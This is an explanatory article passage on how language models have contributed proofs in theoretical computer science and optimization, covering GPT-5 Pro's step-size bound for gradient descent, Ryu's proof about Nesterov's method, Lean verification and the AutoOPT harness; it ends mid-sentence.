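# AI contributions to theoretical computer science, optimization and learning theory

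## What counts as progress in these fields, and how language models are used in them

Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of how much work a computation needs. Optimization studies how to find the input at which a function is smallest or largest, and learning theory studies how much data a method needs before its predictions are accurate. Researchers in all three fields prove theorems, and most of their contributions are either a faster method, with a proof that it is faster, or a proof that no faster method exists. Since August 2025, large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have supplied parts of such proofs. By the autumn of 2026 they were supplying whole proofs, some for problems that specialists had worked on for decades.

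### Bounds and exponents

An upper bound is a guarantee that some method needs at most a certain number of steps, and a lower bound is a proof that every method needs at least a certain number. Upper bounds are usually easier to prove because it is enough to find one method and count its steps, while a lower bound has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of yet.

When the upper and lower bounds match, the question is settled, at least for the methods that the lower bound covers. For example, Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way To Optimize* reports that Eleon Bach and Sophie Huiberts improved the running-time guarantee for the simplex method, a standard tool for planning under constraints, and showed that no algorithm following the same approach could do better. An algorithm that takes a different approach could still improve on their guarantee.

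Theorists express the number of steps as a function of n, the size of the input, and ignore constant factors. A method that takes 5n² steps and one that takes 100n² steps both run in "O(n²)" time, and both have exponent 2. This looks careless until one sees how fast the functions drift apart (logarithms here are to base 2):

| n | n log n | n² |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1 million | about 20 million | 1 trillion |
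| 1 billion | about 30 billion | 1 billion billion |

On a machine that does a billion steps a second, the last row comes to one second, half a minute and about 32 years.

Running times of the form n^k, with k fixed, are polynomial, while times like 2ⁿ are exponential. Theorists treat polynomial times as feasible and exponential times as hopeless, but this division is rough. In 2001, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved an early polynomial guarantee for the simplex method. It contained a term raised to the 30th power, according to Quanta Magazine, and n³⁰ is larger than 2ⁿ until n reaches about 237.

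A better exponent can count as progress even if it saves no time in practice. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) present an algorithm for 3SUM with exponent 1.9992, compared with 2 for the textbook method. At n = 1 billion, this saves less than 2 percent, before counting the constant factors, which they describe as enormous. The result is still important because many researchers believed that no exponent below 2 was possible and had based much other work on that belief.

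### Convex functions and gradient descent

A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. For example, on the graph of f(x) = x², the line from the point at x = −1 (height 1) to the point at x = 3 (height 9) has height 5 at the midpoint x = 1, where the function has height 1. Wherever the graph of a convex function is flat, the function is at its minimum, which is why convex functions are the best-understood class of functions in optimization.

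Gradient descent is the simplest way to reach the minimum. At each step it computes the gradient (in one dimension, the slope), multiplies it by a number η, the step size, and subtracts the result from the current position. *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?* (Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani, 2025) illustrates it on the same function, x², with η = 0.1 and a start at x = 3. The slope of x² is 2x, so each step replaces x by x − 0.2x = 0.8x. The positions are 3, 2.4, 1.92, 1.54 and so on towards 0, and the corresponding function values are 9, 5.76, 3.69 and 2.36.

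How large η can be depends on how abruptly the slope can change. A function is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. For x², the slope changes by twice the distance, so L = 2. By a classical theorem, gradient descent on a convex L-smooth function moves steadily down to the minimal value whenever η is below 2/L, which here is 1. At η = 1, each step replaces x by −x, so a run starting at 3 alternates between 3 and −3 forever. At η = 1.1, it goes from 3 to −3.6, then to 4.32, and keeps moving farther from the minimum.

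Without smoothness, even a tiny gradient descent step can increase the function's value. Barzilai and colleagues give the example of a V-shaped function with slope −1 to the left of 0 and slope 2 to the right. However small the step size η is, gradient descent started at −η/4 jumps across the corner to 3η/4, where the function is six times as high.

Upper and lower bounds in optimization have the same form as elsewhere, but they are usually bounds on the number of steps or the number of queries to the function.

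### Oracles, reductions and hardness

Suppose a host has to seat wedding guests so that no two enemies share a table. Each table has room for everyone. The host does not know who the enemies are, but a cousin does, and will say whether two guests get along, one pair at a time.

An oracle is a black box that an algorithm can query, and the algorithm is measured by how many queries it makes. Suppose a host wants to seat 30 guests at one table, but only if no two of them are enemies, and can learn this only by asking a cousin about one pair at a time. There are 435 pairs, and after 434 friendly answers the last pair might still be enemies, so no method can stop early. This proves a lower bound on the number of queries without having to examine each possible method. In optimization, the oracle is the function itself. The algorithm names a point and receives the function's value there, its gradient,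 or both.

If the host knows who everyone's enemies are, the problem is still easy with two tables. The host seats one guest at the first table, that guest's enemies at the second, their enemies at the first, and so on until the plan is finished or two enemies end up at the same table. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for three tables, although anyone can quickly check a finished plan against the list of enemies. Problems whose solutions are quick to check make up the class NP. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and seating guests at three tables is NP-hard.

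Researchers prove such things with a reduction, a method that turns any fast algorithm for problem B into a fast algorithm for problem A. The host's problem reduces to 3-SAT, which Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), calls the prototypical NP-complete problem (NP-hard and itself in NP). A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, each of the form "this or this or this", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false meets them all. The reduction uses a variable for every guest and every table, meaning "this guest sits here". Each guest yields one condition, that the guest sits at table 1, table 2 or table 3. Each pair of enemies yields three conditions, one for each table, that at least one of the two does not sit there. An assignment that meets all the conditions gives a seating plan, so a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would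 also solve the host's problem quickly.

A reduction also works in reverse, so if seating is hard, then so is 3-SAT. Theorists have mostly used reductions in this second way, to show that one problem is hard because another is. A chain of such reductions usually starts from a hardness assumption, an unproved statement that some problem has no fast algorithm. The most famous is P ≠ NP, which means that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. Others are finer, and state that the exponent in the best known running time for a particular problem cannot be lowered. A host who cannot separate every pair of enemies might also accept a plan that separates nearly as many as the best plan would. Hardness of approximation is the study of when finding even such a plan is NP-hard.

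In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch published a two-year-old note on how good the evidence for these assumptions was. Gasarch had two reasons to believe P ≠ NP. Many people had failed to find a fast algorithm, and a fast algorithm for satisfiability would give one for every problem in NP, which seems too much to hope for. The finer assumptions had no equivalent of the second reason and rested largely on a record of failed attempts. In October 2026 AI models refuted three of them, about 3SUM (whether three of n given numbers sum to zero), shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, and exponential time for 3-SAT. A fourth, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true, and P ≠ NP is still open.

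### What Lean checks, and what it leaves to people

Proofs in these fields run to dozens of pages, and a language model can write a wrong one that reads well. This has led to interest in Lean, a proof assistant, which is software that checks proofs written in its formal language. Translating a statement and its proof into that language is called formalization. Lean's kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in use.

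An incomplete Lean proof can fool a casual user. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and a later theorem that relies on it will still show Lean's marks of approval in the editor. A command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on reveals the gap. In *Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of The Lean Language Reference, Lean's developers put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones. For high-stakes cases, they recommend that a person write the theorem's statement in a trusted file. A separate tool then builds the submitted proof in isolation, replays it through the kernel, and confirms that it proves the statement in the file.

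A proof checker such as Lean cannot verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives an example in which the intended claim is that every prime number above 2 is odd, but the formal version concerns a number p that is prime and equal to 4. No such number exists, and anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepts the theorem. The mistake is easy to spot in a two-line statement, but in a theorem about running time it could be in the definition of a "step", or of the machine that takes it, several files away. Still, reading definitions is far less work than refereeing a long proof, and *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on overseeing AI systems with formal methods, makes this the main argument for Lean. It argues that expert review will not keep pace with model-written mathematics, so people should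 spend their effort on checking the statement.

The statement proved in a Lean file can be weaker than the headline claim. For the result on 3-SAT, *Computational Complexity* notes that the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper. Many results have no formal proof. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that only some of the 372 results OpenAI released on October 6, 2026 came with one. In notes reproduced in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that some of the others "could have issues".

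### Four ways of using a model

"AI proved it" covers several quite different arrangements. They differ in who chooses the next thing to try and who catches the mistakes.

When an expert works with a model in conversation, the expert selects the useful ideas and checks the proof. The proof in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* (2025) came from such a conversation. According to *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the researchers gave ChatGPT a known proof of a related theorem and the statement they wanted to prove, then went back and forth with it, discarding invalid arguments, collecting the facts that held up and verifying every detail themselves. Credit for such a proof is hard to assign, because a model whose ideas are mostly wrong is useful only to someone who can identify the correct ones.

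In the single-prompt approach, a person writes one long prompt containing the problem, the definitions and perhaps some known results or advice. The model thinks for minutes or hours, and the person reads one answer. This gives cleaner evidence of what the model can do, but people can send many prompts and report the one that worked, so the number of failures matters. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* records that when OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success.

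A harness is a program that gives a language model tasks, runs its code and returns the results to it, often thousands of times. The harness also catches the model's mistakes, and the reliability of the results depends on how it checks them. If the task is to find an object with a high score, ordinary code can compute the score. If the task is a proof, Lean can check it, or a second language model can, which requires fewer resources but is less reliable. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model as the checker. Given the instruction "improve gradient descent in machine learning", the system first produced a list of seed statements to work from. Several match theorems that Barzilai and colleagues had published in March of that year. Such a system can produce known results as well as new ones, and only someone who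 knows the literature can tell which are new.

In an autonomous run, the model chooses its own approach and works from the first prompt to the result without human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams report that Claude produced 16 million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one) in the autonomous run that led to the exponent 1.9992. There is no clear line between an autonomous run and a single long prompt, and OpenAI's October results could be classed as either. Most of them came from one prompt to one agent, according to the company's account in Dent (2026), *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI states in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. People still chose the problems before the sessions and often rewrote the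 proofs afterwards.

### Chronology

- August 2025: GPT-5 Pro improves a bound on the step size of gradient descent, a case in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025).
- September 2025: GPT-5 supplies a step in a proof about QMA, a class of problems for quantum computers, which Scott Aaronson recounts in *The QMA Singularity*.
- September 2025: AlphaEvolve, a Google harness, improves bounds in hardness of approximation.
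- October 2025: Ernest Ryu, working with ChatGPT, settles a question about Nesterov's accelerated gradient method that dates from 1983.
- December 2025: GPT-5.2 Pro proves theorems on when more data lowers a method's expected error.
- Early 2026: Google researchers publish case studies of Gemini on approximation, streaming and graph problems.
- During 2026: a model proves, in one session, a lower bound for minimizing a convex function from its values alone.
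- August 1, 2026: OpenAI publishes a theorem on repeated quantum games in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026).
- October 2026: Claude's algorithm refutes the hardness assumptions for 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths.
- October 6, 2026: OpenAI releases a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, among hundreds of other results.
- November 2026: OpenAI publishes a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming and a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, on paths along the edges of polyhedra.

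## The step size of gradient descent: GPT-5 Pro, August 2025

Gradient descent on a convex L-smooth function lowers the function's value at each step whenever the step size η is below 2/L, but the size of the decrease can vary a lot from step to step. Barzilai and colleagues plot the values f(x₀), f(x₁), f(x₂) and so on against the number of steps and join the points with straight lines. They call the result the optimization curve and ask for which step sizes it is convex, meaning that no step lowers the function by more than the previous step.

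The answer matters for deciding when to stop a run, because people often stop when further steps bring little improvement. If the curve is convex, no later step will bring a larger improvement than the current one, though many small gains can still add up. If the curve is not convex, the function value may plateau and then drop sharply, and anyone who stopped on the plateau would miss the drop. This can happen with general functions, but as far as Barzilai and colleagues know, nobody had asked before whether it can happen with smooth convex functions.

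They can, if the step size is large enough. The function that equals x²/2 for x ≤ 1 and x − 1/2 for x > 1 is convex, with L = 1. The table shows two steps of gradient descent on this function from x₀ = −1.8, the starting point that Barzilai and colleagues use for their counterexample.

| Step size η | f(x₀) | f(x₁) | f(x₂) | First decrease | Second decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.620 | 0.405 | 0.101 | 1.215 | 0.304 |
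| 1.75 | 1.620 | 0.850 | 0.080 | 0.770 | 0.770 |
| 1.9 | 1.620 | 1.120 | 0.039 | 0.500 | 1.081 |

At η = 1.9, the first step jumps over the minimum at 0 and lands at 1.62, high up on the straight part. The slope there is only 1, so the next step is shorter and ends at −0.28, close to the minimum. The function's value decreases more than twice as much in the second step as in the first.

In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, Barzilai and colleagues proved that the curve is convex for every η up to 1/L and can be non-convex for any η between 1.75/L and 2/L. They listed the range from 1/L to 1.75/L as an open question in their conclusion.

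### The proof of 1.5/L

On August 20, 2025, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, uploaded the first version to GPT-5 Pro and asked it to improve the condition on the step size without adding any assumptions. According to his account in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, the model reasoned for 17 minutes and 35 seconds and produced a proof that the curve is convex up to 1.5/L. Bubeck needed about 25 minutes to check it.

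Nearly everything in the proof comes from one inequality. A convex function lies on or above each of its tangents. If it is also L-smooth, and its gradients at two points x and y are different, then it must lie above the tangent by a definite amount:

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + |∇f(x) − ∇f(y)|²/(2L)

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient at x, the dot is the inner product (ordinary multiplication in one dimension) and |v|² is the squared length of v. Optimization researchers call this the Bregman inequality, after the Bregman divergence, which is the height of f above its tangent. Dropping the last term leaves the ordinary condition for convexity.

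The extra term is easiest to understand in one dimension. Suppose y is to the right of x, and the slope at y is larger by s. The height of f above the tangent is the area under the graph of the excess slope between the two points. Since the slope can rise by at most L per unit of distance, the excess takes a distance of at least s/L to rise from 0 to s. The smallest possible area is therefore a triangle with base s/L and height s, which has area s²/(2L).

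Writing the Bregman inequality once from x to y and once from y to x, and adding the two, cancels the function values. What remains is called cocoercivity:

(∇f(x) − ∇f(y))·(x − y) ≥ |∇f(x) − ∇f(y)|²/L

Let g₀, g₁ and g₂ be the gradients at x₀, x₁ and x₂, and let d = g₀ − g₁. Let D₀ = f(x₀) − f(x₁) be the decrease in the first step and D₁ = f(x₁) − f(x₂) the decrease in the second. The aim is to show that D₀ − D₁ is never negative.

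GPT-5 Pro starts with a lower bound on D₀. It takes the tangent at x₁ and applies the Bregman inequality at x₀. Since x₀ − x₁ = ηg₀, this gives

D₀ ≥ η g₀·g₁ + |d|²/(2L).

For an upper bound on D₁, it takes the same tangent and applies plain convexity at x₂. Since x₁ − x₂ = ηg₁,

D₁ ≤ η |g₁|².

Subtracting, and using g₀·g₁ − |g₁|² = d·g₁,

D₀ − D₁ ≥ η d·g₁ + |d|²/(2L).

The trouble is that d·g₁ can be negative, and cocoercivity limits how negative. Applied to x₀ and x₁, it gives η d·g₀ ≥ |d|²/L. Replacing g₀ by g₁ + d turns this into

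η d·g₁ ≥ (1/L − η)|d|².

Putting the last two lines together,

D₀ − D₁ ≥ (3/(2L) − η)|d|².

The right-hand side is non-negative when η ≤ 1.5/L. The argument works for any point x₀ in the run, so the same holds for any two consecutive steps, and the whole curve is convex.

### Why the first version stopped at 1/L

Without the term |d|²/(2L), the same calculation would give only (1/L − η)|d|², and the bound would be 1/L, as in the first version. That version compared slopes along the path itself, the broken line from x₀ to x₁ to x₂. At the corner x₁, the slope of f along this path changes from −g₀·g₁ to −|g₁|², a rise of d·g₁. For the slope never to fall, d·g₁ must be nonnegative, and cocoercivity guarantees this only for η ≤ 1/L.

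That is a stricter condition than the question requires, as the function x² shows. Here L = 2, so η = 0.8 is 1.6/L, and each step replaces x by −0.6x. Starting from 3, the run goes to −1.8 and then to 1.08, with function values 9, 3.24 and about 1.17. The decreases shrink, so the optimization curve is convex. But between 3 and −1.8 the path crosses the minimum at 0 and climbs the other side before turning back down, so the height along the path is not convex. The optimization curve includes only the heights at the corners. GPT-5 Pro compared these directly, and the Bregman term made up for some overshooting.

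### How the human authors reached 1.75/L

GPT-5 Pro's proof gives something away when it bounds D₁, because plain convexity omits the extra term. The full Bregman inequality gives the better bound

D₁ ≤ η|g₁|² − |g₁ − g₂|²/(2L).

Restoring this term alone is not enough, because the term is zero if g₂ = g₁. In the revised paper, which Moslem Zamani joined as a coauthor, Barzilai and colleagues also compare x₂ with x₀, a pair that GPT-5 Pro's proof never uses, and this adds the term |g₀ − g₂|². If g₀ and g₁ differ, g₂ cannot equal both, so at least one of the two new terms is positive.

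The revised proof adds up three cases of the Bregman inequality with these weights:

| Inequality | Weight |
|---|---|
| f(x₀) − f(x₁) ≥ η g₀·g₁ + \|d\|²/(2L) | 3/2 |
| f(x₂) − f(x₁) ≥ −η \|g₁\|² + \|g₁ − g₂\|²/(2L) | 1/2 |
| f(x₂) − f(x₀) ≥ −η g₀·(g₀ + g₁) + \|g₀ − g₂\|²/(2L) | 1/2 |

The left-hand sides add up to f(x₀) − 2f(x₁) + f(x₂), which is D₀ − D₁. On the right, the terms with η combine into −(η/2)|d|². The remaining terms are 3|d|²/(4L) and (|g₁ − g₂|² + |g₀ − g₂|²)/(4L). The second of these is smallest when g₂ lies exactly halfway between g₀ and g₁, where it equals |d|²/(8L). Altogether,

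D₀ − D₁ ≥ ½(1.75/L − η)|d|².

So the curve is convex for step sizes up to 1.75/L, and the counterexample shows that this bound can't be raised. In the first table's row for η = 1.75, the gradients are −1.8, 1 and −0.4. The last is halfway between the other two, and the two decreases are equal.

The value 1.75/L is the best guarantee that covers all convex L-smooth functions, but some kinds of function allow larger steps. Le (2025), in *Convexity of Optimization Curves*, gives a short proof that for quadratic functions, such as x², the curve is convex for step sizes up to 2/L. Le also shows that the theorem depends on exact gradients. If each computed gradient may be wrong by up to some fixed percentage, however small, no positive step size guarantees a convex curve, even for quadratics in one dimension. When the first computed gradient is slightly too small and the next slightly too large,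 the second decrease can exceed the first, and it always does if the steps are short enough, because the true gradient then hardly changes between them.

### Could GPT-5 Pro have seen the revised version?

The revised version was already public when Bubeck ran the experiment, so the model's ideas might in principle have come from it, either through training data or through a web search during the session.

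GPT-5 Pro is very unlikely to have seen any version of the paper in training. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5 pro* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as September 30, 2024, more than five months before the first version appeared. That page describes a release from October 2025, and Bubeck used the model in August, but it would be odd for the earlier release to have a later cutoff.

Bubeck read the model's reasoning traces and found no search. Readers have to take the word of an OpenAI employee for this, but the answer also suggests that the model had not seen the revised paper. That paper proves 1.75/L, so a model that had found it would have had little reason to offer 1.5/L. The proofs also differ. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Bubeck describes GPT-5 Pro's proof as a more canonical variant of the argument in the first version, whereas the revised proof needs a clever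 weighting of inequalities. It is safe to conclude that GPT-5 Pro found its proof without the revised paper.

GPT-5 Pro had the first version of the paper, which helped a lot. The PDF contained the question, a proof to improve on, and a counterexample showing that the answer could not be above 1.75/L. The model's reply included a note that 1.5/L was still below the range of the counterexample.

### New mathematics or a few hours of calculation

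In August 2025, Bubeck publicly presented the proof as evidence that GPT-5 Pro could prove new and interesting mathematics. Ernest Ryu, a specialist in convex optimization who, according to OpenAI, later worked with GPT-5 on a problem of his own, was more reserved. Proving a bound of this kind involves choosing known inequalities and combining them. Ryu thought that specialists already knew which inequalities to choose here, that the rest was calculation, and that an experienced PhD student could have done it in a few hours.

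The proofs support Ryu's assessment. Both use only the Bregman inequality and weaker forms of it, applied to pairs of points from the run. Three points make six ordered pairs, so a proof of this type consists of choosing six nonnegative weights such that the function values add up to D₀ − D₁ and the remaining terms on the right cannot be negative. The search space is small and well defined, though the search can still be tedious by hand, and 3/2, 1/2 and 1/2 are not the first weights one would try. Le connects the result to performance estimation, an established line of work in which researchers use numerical optimization to find the worst case for methods like gradient descent.

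In his written account from November 2025, Bubeck judges the difficulty much as Ryu does. He estimates that some experts could have found the improvement within hours and that most would have needed a few days. The account appears in a chapter on the rediscovery of known results, and he describes the aim as finding out whether GPT-5 could get from the first version of the paper to the second.

This is a better description than "new mathematics". On August 20, the statement that the curve is convex up to 1.5/L was not new, because it follows immediately from the revised paper's bound of 1.75/L. GPT-5 Pro's proof was new, but it proved a weaker theorem. If Bubeck had run the experiment between the two versions of the paper, GPT-5 Pro would have improved the best published bound and closed two thirds of the gap between 1/L and 1.75/L. Bubeck argues that the experiment is important because a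 model that can do this could have sped up the research. That seems right, although it would have saved the authors some hours or days of work on a question they had posed themselves and went on to answer in full.

It is unclear how often GPT-5 Pro would succeed at such a task. Bubeck reports that this was the first paper he tried in an experiment of this kind, so he did not select it from several attempts on different papers. But this is only one reported run on one paper, and the problem had a clearly stated gap and a short solution. In another test in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, the physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a rotating black hole. After five minutes it wrongly answered that there were none beyond trivial ones, and someone who did not already know the answer might have believed it. It found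 the symmetries only after Lupsasca gave it an easier version of the problem, in flat space.

The step-size proof was easy to check because it fits on a page and uses textbook inequalities. Neither Bubeck nor anyone else needed Lean to be sure of it. For a researcher who could prove the result only for step sizes up to 1/L, writing a two-sentence prompt and spending 25 minutes checking the answer would have been worthwhile.

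By November 2025, OpenAI had internal models that could reason for a few hours at a time. Bubeck reports that they derived the sharp bound of 1.75/L when given only the question, without the first version of the paper. This result is much stronger than the one from August, but the evidence for it is weaker. The revised paper had been public for months by then, and Bubeck's account does not include the models' proof or training cutoffs, or mention a check for web searches.

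## Accelerated gradient methods: Ernest Ryu's proof with ChatGPT and the AutoOPT system

On an L-smooth convex function, gradient descent with a constant step size η = 1/L guarantees only that the gap between the current value and the minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of steps. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov published a variant that improves this guarantee to 1/k², the best possible rate for methods that use only function values and gradients. Ignoring constants, guaranteeing a gap of at most one millionth takes a million steps with gradient descent and a thousand with Nesterov's method.

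### Nesterov's method and the open question

Nesterov's method takes an ordinary gradient step from a point y to a new point x, and then, as lecture notes from Princeton's *ORF523* (2013) put it, "slides" a little further. One common version is

x_{k+1} = y_k − ∇f(y_k)/L

y_{k+1} = x_{k+1} + (k/(k+3))(x_{k+1} − x_k)

The factor k/(k+3) starts at 0 and approaches 1, so the method carries over more and more of its previous movement. This helps, but the reason is much less clear. Farina (2025), in *Acceleration and momentum*, calls the intuition notoriously hard to grasp.

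The 1/k² guarantee applies to the function's value. A convex function can have many minimizers, like a bowl with a flat bottom, and the guarantee doesn't establish whether the points x_k converge to one of them or keep moving across the bottom forever. Plain gradient descent always converges to one. Nobody knew whether Nesterov's method does too until October 2025, when Uijeong Jang and Ernest Ryu proved, with ChatGPT's help, that it does.

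### Why there is only one limit

In *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, Jang and Ryu start with a simplified version in which time runs continuously. Su, Boyd and Candès had introduced it as a model of Nesterov's method. The position X(t) obeys

X″ + (3/t)X′ + ∇f(X) = 0,

where X′ is the velocity and X″ the acceleration. This is roughly a ball rolling downhill with friction that fades over time.

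Let f* be the minimum value. For any minimizer z, define the energy

E_z(t) = t²(f(X) − f*) + ½|tX′ + 2(X − z)|².

The energy's rate of change is 2t times f(X) − f* − ∇f(X)·(X − z), which is never positive because f is convex. The energy also can't fall below zero, so it approaches a limit, as researchers had known for years.

They also knew that the path stays in a bounded region. It must therefore have at least one limit point, a point to which it comes arbitrarily close at arbitrarily late times, and every limit point is a minimizer. Suppose there are two, z₁ and z₂. Jang and Ryu's proof subtracts one energy from the other. The function values and the squared velocity cancel, and with h = |X − z₁|² − |X − z₂|² the rest is

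t h′ + 2h = E_{z₁} − E_{z₂}.

The right-hand side approaches some number c. Multiplying the equation by t turns the left-hand side into the derivative of t²h, so t²h grows like ct²/2 and h approaches c/2. But h is close to −|z₁ − z₂|² whenever the path is close to z₁, and close to +|z₁ − z₂|² whenever the path is close to z₂. Since h has only one limit, these two values must be equal, which means z₁ = z₂.

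Earlier researchers had replaced the 3 in the friction term with a larger number r and proved convergence by showing that the integrals of t(f(X) − f*) and t|X′|² over all time are finite. Their technique fails at r = 3, and Jang and Ryu conjecture that the integrals can be infinite there even if the path converges. If so, attempts to extend the technique to r = 3 could not have succeeded.

The same subtraction also gives a proof for the original method, which takes separate steps. Jang and Ryu think they could have done that part without AI in a day or two. But simplifying to continuous time was important, because GPT-5 and its successors failed when asked to prove the original version directly.

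### Three evenings with GPT-5 Pro

Ryu had thought the 1.5/L proof fairly routine and wanted a harder test. According to OpenAI, he picked a problem that others had attempted but that might still have a short proof, and worked on it for three consecutive evenings, not expecting the model to contribute much to a longstanding question.

About 80 percent of GPT-5 Pro's arguments were wrong. Jang and Ryu filtered these out and decided when an approach was exhausted. When an idea looked new, even if it was only partly right, they extracted the useful part and asked the model to develop it. The paper credits ChatGPT with producing the final argument but does not record who first suggested subtracting the energies, a step that Ryu and several other specialists had missed in earlier attempts.

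Ryu and Jang announced the continuous result on X on October 21 and the original one on October 24. The same day, Boț, Fadili and Nguyen sent them a manuscript that also proved the original version. It built on the October 21 post, so once the subtraction was public, experts needed at most three days to prove the original version.

Jang and Ryu later reported that GPT-5 Pro could prove the continuous result from a single prompt, on the third trial. The prompt, by James R. Lee, suggested looking at pairs of possible limit points. Jang and Ryu call this a mild hint, but it directs the model to the crucial step. The printed proof also has a gap that they do not mention. It subtracts the integral of t(f(X) − f*) from the energy and then assumes that the result is bounded below. That would be justified if the integral were finite, but this is one of the two integrals that Jang and Ryu suspect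 can be infinite. The proof is therefore incomplete as printed, though it does contain the subtraction of energies, and one can repair it with the original energy and the argument above.

The first version of Jang and Ryu's paper also claimed partial results for r between 1 and 3, but they withdrew these after finding another error, which invalidated the whole argument. ChatGPT had generated that argument, and they had checked it less carefully because it was not the main result.

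### Finding worst cases numerically

Sorting good arguments from bad ones by hand is slow, but optimization researchers can automate part of this with performance estimation, which Drori and Teboulle introduced in 2014 to compute a given method's worst-case performance. Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta (2026) built a harness called AutoOPT around this tool in *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research*.

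Finding the worst case of an N-step method means searching over infinitely many functions. But a run uses the function at only N + 1 points, so the worst case depends only on the positions, gradients and values at those points and at a minimizer. A list of these comes from some L-smooth convex function exactly when the Bregman inequality holds for every ordered pair of points in it, so a computer can search over lists instead of functions. The positions and gradients enter only through their inner products. Written in terms of these products, the search is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software solves reliably.

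The software also finds a nonnegative weight for each inequality. Adding the inequalities, each multiplied by its weight, proves that no function is worse than the one found. The weights 3/2, 1/2 and 1/2 in the proof of 1.75/L are a small certificate of this kind. In *Finding Simple Proofs for First-Order Optimization*, Thomsen, Upadhyaya and colleagues think the field suits language models partly because many of its proofs have a form that one can search for and simplify.

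### The four stages of AutoOPT

AutoOPT begins with numerical design. An agent asks the user which functions the method should handle, what quantity it should minimize and how many steps it may take. The agent writes the problem out mathematically, waits for approval, and then writes code that treats the step sizes as unknowns and searches for the method with the best worst-case performance. This problem is not convex, so an ordinary solver may get stuck at a local optimum. Branch and bound avoids this by dividing the candidates into regions, computing how good a method in each region could be, and discarding the regions that can't beat the best method found so far. It takes a lot of computation, and AutoOPT runs it only if the user asks.

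The output is a large table of numbers. For a 25-step method, it contains 325 step sizes, plus the weights that certify the method. In the symbolic stage, a language model looks for a formula that fits the table and works for every N. It then rewrites the method so that a computer needs to store only a few vectors, and turns the weights into a readable proof. The user approves or edits the material before it goes to the model, and can ask follow-up questions.

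AutoOPT treats all of this as a candidate until Lean and a separate checking tool have accepted the proof and people have compared the formal statements with the paper. *LongTails* (2026), a later system, also includes the algorithm's oracle query budget in the Lean statement, so the assumptions and the bound are checked together.

People do the interpretation and writing. Kim and colleagues argue that new proofs are no longer scarce and that researchers should hold back results that are correct but not interesting enough.

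"End-to-end automation" is a generous description of AutoOPT, since people choose the problem and approve the work at every stage. AutoOPT does the specialist work in between, and does it cheaply. Kim and colleagues used a laptop and a $200-a-month ChatGPT subscription.

### Lemniscate acceleration and ITEM-f

In the first case study, the aim was to make the gradient small after N steps. This is useful in practice because a user can measure the gradient, but usually can't measure the gap to an unknown minimum. AutoOPT computed numerical solutions for N = 1 to 25, with branch and bound for N up to 5. From these, the language model found that all the coefficients come from one decreasing sequence, with ρ₀ = 1 and ρ_{N+1} = 0, that satisfies

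Ω(ρ_k − ρ_{k+1})² = ρ_k(1 − ρ_{k+1}²) for k = 0, ..., N.

For each N, only one number Ω allows such a sequence. With the abbreviations a_k = (1 + ρ_k²)/(2ρ_k) and b_k = (1 + ρ_k²)/(1 − ρ_k²), the method starts at x₀ with z₀ = 0 and repeats

z_{k+1} = z_k − Ω(a_{k+1} − a_k)∇f(x_k)/L

x_{k+1} = x_k − ∇f(x_k)/L + (b_{k+1} − b_{k+2})z_{k+1}.

For N = 1, the equations give ρ₁ = √2 − 1 and Ω = 1 + √2, and the method reduces to one gradient step of size √2/L. In general, if x* is a minimizer,

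|∇f(x_N)|² ≤ L²|x₀ − x*|²/Ω² ≤ ϖ⁴L²|x₀ − x*|²/(N + 1)⁴.

Here ϖ ≈ 2.622 is the lemniscate constant, the ratio of perimeter to diameter for a figure-eight curve called the lemniscate, as π is for the circle. Kim and colleagues named the method lemniscate acceleration after the constant, and know of no earlier link between it and optimization.

The rate 1/N⁴ was already known to be the best possible. Running one existing method for the first half of the steps and another for the second half achieves it with a constant of 64. The new method's constant, ϖ⁴, is about 47.27, which saves about 7 percent of the steps in a long run for the same guarantee. The practical gain is small, and the result is interesting mostly because a single method with an unexpected structure achieves the rate.

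The Lean project for this method has 7,384 lines and contains proofs of ten theorems, including the guarantee above. The theorems do not cover the method's optimality among methods of its type, which branch and bound certified numerically for runs of up to five steps.

The second case study concerns strongly convex functions, which stay convex even after one subtracts (μ/2)|x|² for some μ > 0. Taylor and Drori had computed the best step sizes for reducing the gap in function value, but only as numbers, for up to five steps and one ratio of μ to L. AutoOPT found formulas for every N, μ and L. The resulting method, ITEM-f, guarantees

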